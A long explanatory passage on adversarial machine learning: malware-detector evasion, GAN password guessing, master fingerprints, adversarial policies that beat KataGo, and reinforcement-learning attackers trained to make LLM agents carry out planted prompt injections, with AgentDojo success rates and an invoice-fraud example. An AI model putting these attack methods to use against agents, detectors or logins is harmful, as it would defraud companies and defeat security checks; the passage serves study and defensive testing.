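All of MalGAN's results concern lists of numbers, which a computer can't run as programs. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, which contains the detector's lists, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs. Turning a program into a list is easy, but there is generally no way to turn an altered list back into a program, because many programs share the same list and some lists correspond to no program.

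A real attack therefore has to meet four conditions that don't apply to editing a list of features. The attacker must be able to make the change in an actual program. The program must still do what it did before. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive any processing the defender does before detection, such as removing code that never runs. MalGAN's rule of only adding features meets the second condition only partly, since nobody built and ran the resulting programs. The defender's processing could also remove any unused function calls added to evade detection.

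Changing one feature of a real program can also change others. Suppose a detector adds up weights and flags any program with a total above 0, and a malicious program scores 1.0. Adding a harmless-looking function with a weight of −1.5 would lower the total to −0.5. But if that function needs two supporting functions to work, and the detector weights each at 0.4, the total rises to 0.3 and the program is still flagged. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra additions side-effect features. They can help or hurt the attacker, who usually can't calculate them in advance.

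Two theorems in the paper describe how attacks on the feature list relate to attacks with real programs. If no permitted change to the list fools the detector, no real program can fool it either. A change that does fool the detector guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce any permitted change to the list in a real object without side effects. Digital images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. The objection therefore applies strongly to MalGAN and much less to AdvGAN.

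Using a data set of 170,000 real Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that adds code from harmless apps to malicious ones. It automatically produced thousands of apps that evaded a leading academic malware detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app. They assumed full knowledge of the detector and used program analysis instead of a GAN. GAN attacks also moved closer to working on real files. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) lists several successors to MalGAN, including GAPGAN, which attacks detectors that read a file's raw bytes.

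### Passwords and fingerprints

A GAN can learn to guess passwords just by imitating real ones, with no added term in its training objective. People tend to choose similar passwords, so a generator that imitates real ones closely also guesses well. In *PassGAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and colleagues (2017) trained a Wasserstein GAN on 23.7 million leaked passwords and tested it on about 2 million that were not in the training set. It matched 34.2 percent of the test passwords after about 7 billion distinct guesses.

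HashCat, a cracking program that applies hand-written rules to known passwords, was much more efficient than PassGAN. Using a standard set of rules, it matched 31.8 percent of the same test set with 362 million guesses. PassGAN matched 15.1 percent with about as many guesses and needed 5.06 billion, 14 times as many, to overtake HashCat. Hitaj and colleagues reply that a generator can keep producing guesses after the rules run out, and that an attacker can use both tools. Adding PassGAN's 7 billion guesses to HashCat's did yield 51 percent more matches. This argument holds for an attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses against it freely. Against a login page that locks after a few failures, the tool with the best early guesses has the advantage.

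Language models have since overtaken GANs at password guessing as well. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, reports that PassGPT, a small language model trained on leaked passwords, recovered 41.9 percent of a test set, compared with 23.3 percent for the best GANs. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) attributes PassGAN's unstable training to the generator's final layer, which must choose between separate characters and can cause vanishing gradients.

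In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) used a GAN to make fingerprints that each match many people. Phone sensors read only part of a finger, and a phone stores several partial prints, any one of which will unlock it. The researchers trained the GAN to imitate fingerprint images. Then, without changing it further, they searched its noise inputs for those whose prints matched the most people according to a commercial matching program. With the program set to accept a wrong print once in 1,000 comparisons, one generated print matched 22.5 percent of the people in the test set. With 12 stored prints per person, a random print would match about 1.2 percent if the comparisons were independent. On two matching programs that the search had not used, a similar print matched 2.8 and 3.6 percent of people. The tests compared image files in software, so they don't show that a fake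 finger would open a phone.

### Do criminals use such methods?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, most of which looked unlike anything in its training data. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the attackers in a sample of 100 pages had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

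This evidence would miss fully successful attacks, because it includes only pages that the detector found doubtful. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their evidence on the effort involved is more persuasive because it explains why a criminal would not bother with such an attack. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. MalGAN's million or more queries train a generator that can then alter new samples without further queries, but a criminal who wants to get one campaign through has little use for that. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin,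 head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature.

A deployed system may not give the attacker any verdicts to learn from. Facebook's spam detector, another case described by Apruzzese and colleagues, has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers block attacks at scale, including repeated queries, and the final decision is not instantaneous. Spammers may never find out which layer stopped them, or whether a model was involved. Without prompt verdicts, neither MalGAN nor the black-box version of AdvGAN can keep its surrogate up to date. Academic work rarely considers the expense of dealing with such obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from the leading security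 conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found three that gave a cost in money.

Publications from 2025 and 2026 give little sign that GANs have become more important as attack tools. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, covers data in rows and columns, including feature lists like MalGAN's. It finds that GANs dominate the cybersecurity attacks that rely on a trained generator, but that this work shows "minimal innovation" and lacks a standard way to compare results. Only 15 of the studies it reviews test whether an attack also works on a different model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a detector in commercial use, searching for changes with gradients instead of a GAN. It also considers an attacker who tries changes at random and keeps the best.

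*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that monitor network traffic for intruders, because outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or query it, and because the features of network traffic constrain one another. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model a more practical attack. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for what real attackers do, so it adds an argument to their case but no new observations.

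*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes first-hand attempts to break AI products before criminals do. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods also require a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial AI systems don't provide. The report recommends that testers start with simple techniques and combine several weaknesses across the whole system, because real attackers are more likely to do the same.

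## How is a model trained to defeat one particular agent?

Researchers usually hold the target agent fixed and train a second model, the attacker, by trial and error to make it fail. The attacker tries something, the target responds, and a check scores the outcome. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers have tried this on simulated robots and on programs that play the board game Go, where the attackers beat strong opponents despite being very bad at the task itself.

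### Freezing the target

AdvGAN kept its target classifier fixed while the generator trained. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did the same with targets that act over many steps. It starts from a game between an attacker and a victim. In each state s, the attacker takes an action a and the victim takes an action v, and the two actions together determine what happens next. If both players keep learning, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, which is one reason GANs are hard to train.

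Gleave and colleagues therefore fix the victim's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The victim then responds to the same situation with the same probabilities in every game, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like gravity or the floor. In symbols,

T_attacker(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's fixed policy

where T gives the probabilities of the next state. Only one player is still making choices, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker has to find actions that maximise

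R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

For the invoice agent, the attacker model's action would be to write an invoice. The environment would include the agent with its whole configuration, and the reward could be 1 if a payment to the wrong account reached the queue and 0 otherwise. A new system prompt would change the environment, so an attack learned against the old prompt might stop working.

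Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. They also gave the attacker unlimited play against the victim, but no access to the victim's weights. Unlimited play is a much stronger assumption for an outsider, but it suits a developer testing its own agent or an attacker who has a copy.

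### Simulated robots

The victims in these experiments were publicly released policies for two-player robot games, which other researchers had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

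In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games, while the trained attacker won 86 percent. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether the runner failed against any unfamiliar opponent, Gleave and colleagues gave it opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all. These won less than 1 percent of games. In a penalty shoot-out game, however, such opponents won up to 30 to 50 percent of the time, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the attacker's success there.

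They also hid the attacker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The masked runner beat the attacker in 99 percent of games, so the attacker had been winning by influencing what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way. However, the masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78 percent of games instead of 47 percent. An agent that reads email faces a similar trade-off, because it would be safe from instructions injected into messages if it never opened them, but it couldn't do its job.

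The method worked less well in other games. In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses immediately, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games. The attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly with four-legged robots, which have fewer joint positions to vary. The published win rates come from the best of five training runs against each victim. The 3 percent figure doesn't include the other runs or the search for good training settings.

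### Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program can also search ahead, and "visits" measure how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it plays much better than the best humans.

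The researchers started the attacker's network from random weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly stronger KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required grey-box access, meaning the researchers could run the network on any position, but the attack didn't use its weights.

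An attacker that starts as a random network almost always loses to KataGo, so it would rarely have a win to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games, a threshold they later raised to 75 percent. The attacker could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method includes side tasks such as predicting which player will own each point on the board.

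The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The table gives both attackers' win rates against KataGo without the passing restriction.

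| Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | No search | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | No search | 100% |
| Ring capture | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring capture | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Ring capture | 10,000,000 | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the true rate in the last row could plausibly be from about 58 to 84 percent. At the last row's setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so searching further is not a practical defence. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

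Training the first attacker took 0.13 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The second took 14.0 percent, a large amount for anyone but a well-funded team. However, a version trained with 7.6 percent won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went into running KataGo with a lot of search during training. The second attacker played fewer than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo had.

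Both attackers play Go badly against anyone else. A Go novice on the research team beat them both. The second attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues looked for such a loop because it suggests that the attacker exploits a specific weakness and hasn't found a more efficient way to play well. The attacker was at a disadvantage against people because it predicted their replies with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

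The trained network also did poorly against strong programs it had never trained on, winning only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Its strategy transferred much better. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then used the ring capture without computer help to beat a separately run KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games. The expert also beat Leela Zero this way. A trained attacker can therefore be useful for discovering a flaw even if the attacker itself works against only one system. Later attempts to train the ring weakness out of KataGo only partly succeeded.

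### Why text needs a different method

Training a GAN's generator requires outputs that can change gradually, which words cannot do. A language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so a small change to those probabilities either leaves the token the same or replaces it with a different one. As a result, no gradient can pass back through the draw from the judge to the model that wrote the text.

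The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* lists three ways around this problem. One is to replace the random choice of each word with a smooth approximation that blends several words. Another is to generate continuous values and convert them to words afterwards. The third is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that needs only a score for each finished text. According to *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), REINFORCE gives gradient estimates that are correct on average but very noisy, while smooth approximations are less noisy but biased. An outside attacker has fewer options, because an email can't contain a blend of words and a deployed agent doesn't return gradients.

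*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used the score-based approach to build a GAN that writes text. It treats the generator as a policy whose actions are tokens, and the discriminator's judgement of the complete text as the reward. To estimate the value of a half-written sentence, it completes the sentence in several ways and uses the resulting scores. GANs never became the standard way to generate text. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) reports that they produced worse text than models trained to predict the next word, and that they suffered from mode collapse. Learning from a score was still useful for attacks, because the score can come from sources other than a discriminator, such as a check on whether an agent sent the wrong email.

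### Learning from a score

Let π_θ(x) be the probability that an attacker model with weights θ writes the message x, and R(x) the score that the message earns. The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(x) R(x)

with the sum running over all possible messages. Because the target is frozen, changing θ affects how often the attacker model writes each message but not what the message scores. The gradient of π_θ(x) equals π_θ(x) times the gradient of log π_θ(x), so

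∇J(θ) = E[R(x) ∇ log π_θ(x)]

where E is the average over messages that the attacker model writes itself. This is the policy gradient. The attacker can calculate ∇ log π_θ(x) from its own model, and needs only the number R(x) from outside. In practice, the model writes a batch of messages, the attacker collects the scores, and training makes each message more likely in proportion to its score. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average score so far, so that messages scoring below average become less likely. This reduces the noise.

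The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The simplest version of training therefore uses one score for the whole message to adjust the probability of every token, including tokens that made no difference. It takes many messages to separate the useful wording from the rest.

The parts of this arrangement correspond roughly to those of a GAN:

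| Role | GAN | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the samples | Generator | Attacker model |
| Receives the samples | Discriminator, which keeps learning | Target agent, which stays fixed |
| Defines success | Real data, which the samples should resemble | A success check, such as whether a payment went to the wrong account |
| Guides the next attempt | A gradient | A score |

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that an ordinary GAN can be described as reinforcement learning in an environment where the generator's actions can't affect the reward. In their description, the reward depends on whether an image was real, which the generator can't influence. An attacker model does affect its reward, because its messages can make the agent fail, so training one is a more typical reinforcement learning problem.

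### A worked example

Suppose an attacker model can write three families of message, A, B and C, which succeed against the target in 0, 10 and 40 percent of attempts. A success scores 1 and a failure 0. The model has one adjustable number for each family, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

π_i = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B) + exp(θ_C))

All three numbers start at 0, so each family has a probability of one third and the expected success rate is (0 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.167. For softmax, the policy gradient simplifies to

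∂J/∂θ_i = π_i (r_i − J)

where r_i is the family's success rate. This gives −0.056 for A, −0.022 for B and 0.078 for C. A step of size 10 changes the three numbers to −0.56, −0.22 and 0.78, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.16, 0.23 and 0.61. The expected success rate rises to about 0.268. B becomes less likely even though it sometimes works, because it works less often than the average message. Further steps of the same size continue the trend:

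| Steps taken | A | B | C | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.346 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.385 |

### An early attack on a chatbot

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) brought this approach to language models. An attacker model wrote questions, a large chatbot answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The attacker and the chatbot were both based on DeepMind's Gopher model.

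The researchers first used the attacker model without further training, prompting it to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 questions, and the classifier judged the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7 percent) offensive. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The reward was about 0.1 for a reply with p = 0.1, 0.7 for p = 0.5 and 2.3 for p = 0.9, so the attacker could learn from replies that were only slightly more offensive than usual.

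At the setting with the highest success rate, more than 40 percent of the model's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it worked well, so the model kept producing variations of that question. The chatbot had no tools, and a failure was an offensive reply, as judged by a classifier that made mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much damage an attacker could do to an agent.

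### Narrowing to one trick

The three-message example shows why this happens. After five steps, the attacker model writes C 95 percent of the time, and nothing in the objective rewards it for continuing to write B. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, training on simple problems of this kind tends towards a policy that always makes the same choice.

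Against a frozen target, the best solution is to repeat the most successful message. This resembles mode collapse in a GAN, which is a failure of training because the generator can reach its best score only by reproducing all of the data. The weighted coin's generator also settled on one answer while its discriminator stayed fixed, but that discriminator was later updated, whereas a frozen agent never is.

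A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to find as many working tricks as possible, since blocking C would leave B working, whereas a criminal may need only one. Perez and colleagues dealt with this by penalising the attacker model for moving away from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the attacker in the example maximises expected success minus β times this divergence from the initial equal probabilities. The best probabilities are proportional to exp(r_i/β). With β = 0.2, they are about 0.10 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.74 for C, and the expected success rate is 31 percent, compared with 40 percent from using only C. Perez and colleagues found the same trade-off between success and variety. With a weaker penalty, the attacker drew offensive replies more often but asked less varied questions. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied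 and as effective as a set written by paid human testers.

Later researchers rewarded attackers directly for variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a reward for trying something new, and measures both how often the attacker's messages work and how much they differ. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes such rewards as a response to earlier attackers that had become nearly deterministic.

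An attacker may also settle on a less effective trick. Suppose the model initially writes C only 1 percent of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. Each family's gradient is multiplied by its probability, so C's number hardly moves while B's rises quickly. After ten steps of size 10, B's probability is 93 percent and C's has fallen to 0.8 percent, even though C works four times as often as B.

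With exact gradients and enough steps, the attacker would still reach C. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, if the steps are small enough, the gap to the best possible score shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves a similar result for gradients estimated from samples, but notes that a bad starting point can leave the policy on a long plateau where progress is very slow. Someone training the attacker with a limited number of attempts might reasonably conclude that 10 percent was the best it could do.

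### When success is rare

Against a well-defended agent, nearly every early attempt fails. If the success rates in the example were 100 times lower, at 0, 0.1 and 0.4 percent, the same first step would raise C's probability only from 0.333 to 0.336. Larger steps would help if the attacker knew the exact gradient, but it has to estimate the gradient from a sample of messages. The chance that all eight messages in a batch fail is 23 percent with the original success rates and almost 99 percent with the lower ones.

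A batch of failures is useless to a popular training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each message in a batch, GRPO computes

A_i = (R_i − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

and makes the message more or less likely according to A_i. If one message in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, every numerator is zero, and the scores give the model nothing to learn from. A batch in which every message succeeds has the same problem.

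*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for any input is close to zero whenever the scores barely vary. This also holds for PPO, the method that Gleave and colleagues used. Optimisers that automatically rescale gradients don't solve the problem, because inputs with more varied scores still dominate each update. An attacker training on many tasks at once would therefore learn mostly from the tasks where it already sometimes succeeds.

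The attackers of KataGo avoided this by first training against weaker versions of it. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PISmith* that someone training a prompt injection attacker can't easily do the same, because the target and its defences determine how hard the task is. They used standard GRPO to train an attacker against a model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist injection. The average score stayed close to zero, and the attacker's messages became more and more alike. Training reinforced the exact wording of the few messages that happened to work, whether or not the wording mattered. The attacker then explored less, which made further successes even less likely.

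Yin and colleagues added two corrections. The first rewards variety in the messages, but only when variety falls below a threshold. Without the threshold, this reward would overwhelm the weak signal from rare successes early in training, and the messages would turn into random text. The second gives successful messages extra weight when they are rare, so that the many failures in a batch don't outweigh them. Both corrections weaken as the success rate rises.

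*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) changes the score instead. Another language model compares each new message with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. Two failed messages can then receive different scores, so the attacker can learn before its first success. However, the comparison is only a guess about what would fool the target, so the attacker could learn to get higher scores without getting any closer to a successful attack. Chen and colleagues guard against this by adjusting the weight of the comparison during training so that it doesn't outweigh real successes once they appear.

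Chen and colleagues' attacker gets 260 attempts for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, while the second Go attacker trained on about a million games. Even 260 attempts would be too many for the fraudulent supplier, so the researchers also test attacks prepared in advance on other models and tasks. An attacker can try these on the real target without training against it.

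## How well do trained attackers do against language-model agents?

On simulated office tasks, the best trained attackers get small commercial models to carry out a planted instruction in roughly half to four-fifths of test cases. They do much worse against stronger models unless they can practise on the model they are attacking. Much of their success comes from making many attempts. Groups of people still find attacks that automated methods miss.

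### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), one set of simulated workplaces that covers an office suite with email, calendar and files, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging program Slack. The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and Chen and colleagues use a version with 949 cases. Each case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread mail, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The banking part, which is closest to the invoice agent, combines 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals to make 144 cases.

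The attacker's text fills placeholders in the simulated emails, files and other records, in places where an outsider could plausibly have written something. The agent then works on the user's task with simulated tools. Afterwards, a program inspects the mailbox or account to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task. The benchmark also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete that request, a failed attack is little evidence that the agent resists attacks.

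AgentDojo's six hand-written attack templates are the usual baseline. An average over the whole benchmark can hide large differences between its parts. When Hofer and colleagues stated the attacker's goal with no attempt at persuasion, the small open model Qwen3-4B carried it out in about 25 percent of Slack cases and almost never in the office or travel cases.

### Results on small commercial models

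Chen and colleagues' attacker, AutoInject, starts afresh on each test case. It is a small model of 1.5 billion parameters that appends up to 30 tokens to a fixed, hand-written message. It has black-box access to the agent, but it receives feedback on whether each attempt worked and, in the main experiments, whether the agent also finished the user's task. It stops when both happen or after 260 attempts.

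Yin and colleagues built PISmith, a 4-billion-parameter attacker model that trains on many cases together and then writes complete messages for new ones. It also has only black-box access. They trained it on the office tasks and tested it on the full benchmark, which includes those tasks. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attacker reached its goal. For one attempt, the figure is the average over ten single tries.

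| Target | Best hand-written template | AutoInject, up to 260 attempts | PISmith, 1 attempt | PISmith, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 50% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 48% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 40% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 6% | 13% | – | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran behind an additional commercial filter, so its low figures don't describe the model alone.

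Counting only PISmith's single attempt leaves out its training. *AutoDojo* (2026), which re-ran the attack, gives a training schedule of 44,800 messages (7 attacker goals × 40 user tasks × 10 passes × 16 messages each time). AutoInject could use up to about 247,000 attempts on the full benchmark, but it succeeded less often than PISmith against all three models that both teams attacked. Learning across cases therefore seems worthwhile, although the two attackers also differ in size and in how much of the message they write.

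Yin and colleagues made PISmith's training more varied by adding tasks from AgentDyn, a harder benchmark built on AgentDojo in which the material the agent reads also contains harmless instructions it should follow. PISmith's success rate against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo rose from 24 to 52 percent with one attempt, and from 38 to 75 percent with ten. The original figures therefore reflected the limits of the attacker's training as much as the model's resistance.

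Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues earlier argued in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) that defences which resist fixed attacks need testing against stronger attacks. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, trains against a well-defended target and an easier one at the same time, so that it has some successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues re-ran RL-Hammer on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that tests a single decision by the agent. With one attempt, RL-Hammer succeeded in 94 percent of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 86 percent against GPT-5-nano, compared with 99 and 95 percent for PISmith.

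PISmith scored 95 percent against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent but 24 percent on AgentDojo, so its results depend heavily on the benchmark. AgentDojo requires the agent to work through several steps, choose the right tool and fill in the right recipient or amount. A fraudster who wants a payment from the invoice agent faces the same difficulties.

### Larger and newer models

The strongest recent results come from attackers that trained against the target or a closely related model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains an attacker in stages, starting a new stage only if the attacker already has some success against the next target. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 6.1 percent of AgentDyn cases before it trained against GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial OpenAI model, and in 45 percent afterwards.

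GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the same family, was much harder to attack. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded against it in 2.9 percent of cases with one attempt and 7.3 percent with ten. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, so these rates are a lower bound on what a trained attacker could achieve. Before training, the success rates against Terra were slightly lower than these, which suggests that training on Sol could work too.

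*Heads of Security* (2026) re-ran RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in the family. An attacker trained on Luna succeeded in 36 to 40 percent of cases, depending on how much Luna reasoned before acting. Attackers trained only on open models succeeded in 0 to 4 percent. Someone who wants to attack a current commercial model this way must query it many times during training, which its developer can notice and limit.

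### How much does the training add?

Comparing AutoInject with a fixed template doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the template gets one wording and AutoInject gets up to 260. Chen and colleagues built a baseline that trains no model but has the same number of attempts and the same scoring as AutoInject. It randomly changes 30 percent of the best text so far and keeps any improvement. Its success rate was 45 percent against GPT-4.1-nano and 46 percent against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 48 and 50 percent for AutoInject. Most of AutoInject's advantage over templates on these two models therefore came from repeated attempts and keeping the improvements.

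Training mattered more against other targets. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, random changes had a 34 percent success rate and AutoInject had 58 percent. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 4.8 and 11.5 percent. A second experiment, on the banking tasks, kept the attacker model but removed both its training and the model that compares failed attempts. The success rate fell only from 97.7 to 90.5 percent against GPT-4.1-nano, but from 36.6 to 17.4 percent against GPT-5-nano.

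Part of the attack message is written by hand, which makes it harder to tell how much the training contributes. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that they added the trained ending to AgentDojo's plainest template, but their appendix describes a more elaborate template in which the attacker poses as the user. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the plain template alone succeeds in 0.5 percent of cases and the elaborate one alone in 23.6 percent. If the appendix is right, the hand-written template accounts for a good part of the attack's success.

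A capable model can also attack well without being trained to attack. Hofer and colleagues gave GPT-5 written instructions, and it succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 44.6 percent of attempts. AutoInject reached 42.5 percent on the same tasks, though the two studies may not count attempts in the same way. The attacker model's ability made a large difference when one attack had to work across many tasks. In that setting, GPT-5 succeeded in 45.2 percent of attempts and the smaller GPT-5-mini in 10.7 percent. Safety training also hindered GPT-5-mini, which sometimes refused to write an attack and occasionally wrote one that warned the target not to trust it.

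Access to the target's weights helped less than one might expect. The method that uses the weights to choose which tokens to swap succeeded in about 23 percent of attempts on Qwen3-4B, half the rate of GPT-5 as an attacker with black-box access. In a smaller test, swapping tokens at random worked at least as well as using the gradient to choose them.

Training is essential when attacks rarely succeed, provided the method can cope with having so few successes. Yin and colleagues tested attackers on 13 sets of question-answering and similar tasks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the injection-resistant open model on which standard training had stalled. With one attempt, the average success rate was 5 percent for the standard training method, 48 percent for RL-Hammer and 87 percent for PISmith. These were not agent tasks, but the ranking was the same against this model on InjecAgent, where the rates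 were 6, 98 and 99 percent. Yin and colleagues left the model out of their AgentDojo tests because it completed too few of the users' tasks.

### What a success rate means

Suppose a forged invoice has a 2 percent chance of fooling the invoice agent, and a fraudster sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. A rate that sounds negligible for one attempt may therefore be dangerous for an agent that reads mail from strangers all day.

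However, attempts against the same agent are usually not independent. Suppose a flaw lets the attack succeed every time on 2 percent of the agent's tasks, and the attack always fails on the rest. The average success rate is again 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is still only 2 percent. Published results fall between these extremes. The table compares measured success rates over ten attempts with the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

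| Attacker and target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts if independent | 10 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith on GPT-4o-mini | 62% | over 99.9% | 78% |
| PISmith on GPT-5-nano | 24% | 94% | 38% |
| *Climbing the Hill* on Terra, before training on it | 1.9% | 17% | 6.1% |
| *Climbing the Hill* on Sol | 2.9% | 25% | 7.3% |

The formula overstates the result whenever some cases are easier than others, because extra attempts add nothing on cases where the attack has already succeeded and little on cases where it almost never succeeds. An attacker that has come to rely on one trick also gains less from repeated attempts, because its messages are similar.

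Hofer and colleagues found that two attacks with nearly the same average success rate can differ greatly in how many tasks they work on. GPT-5 attacked another copy of GPT-5, either with a message tailored to each task or with one designed to work across tasks. Both succeeded in about 4.6 percent of attempts. But over four runs of the search with six tests each, the tailored messages worked at least once on about 14 percent of the task pairs, and the general ones on 30 percent. The share of task pairs where an attack worked at least once is the more useful measure for a company that wants to know how many of its agent's tasks are exposed.

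Fraudsters who don't mind which company pays can send one invoice to each of 100 companies. At a 2 percent success rate, two invoices will succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The fraudsters also avoid repeated failures at a single company, which might alert someone.

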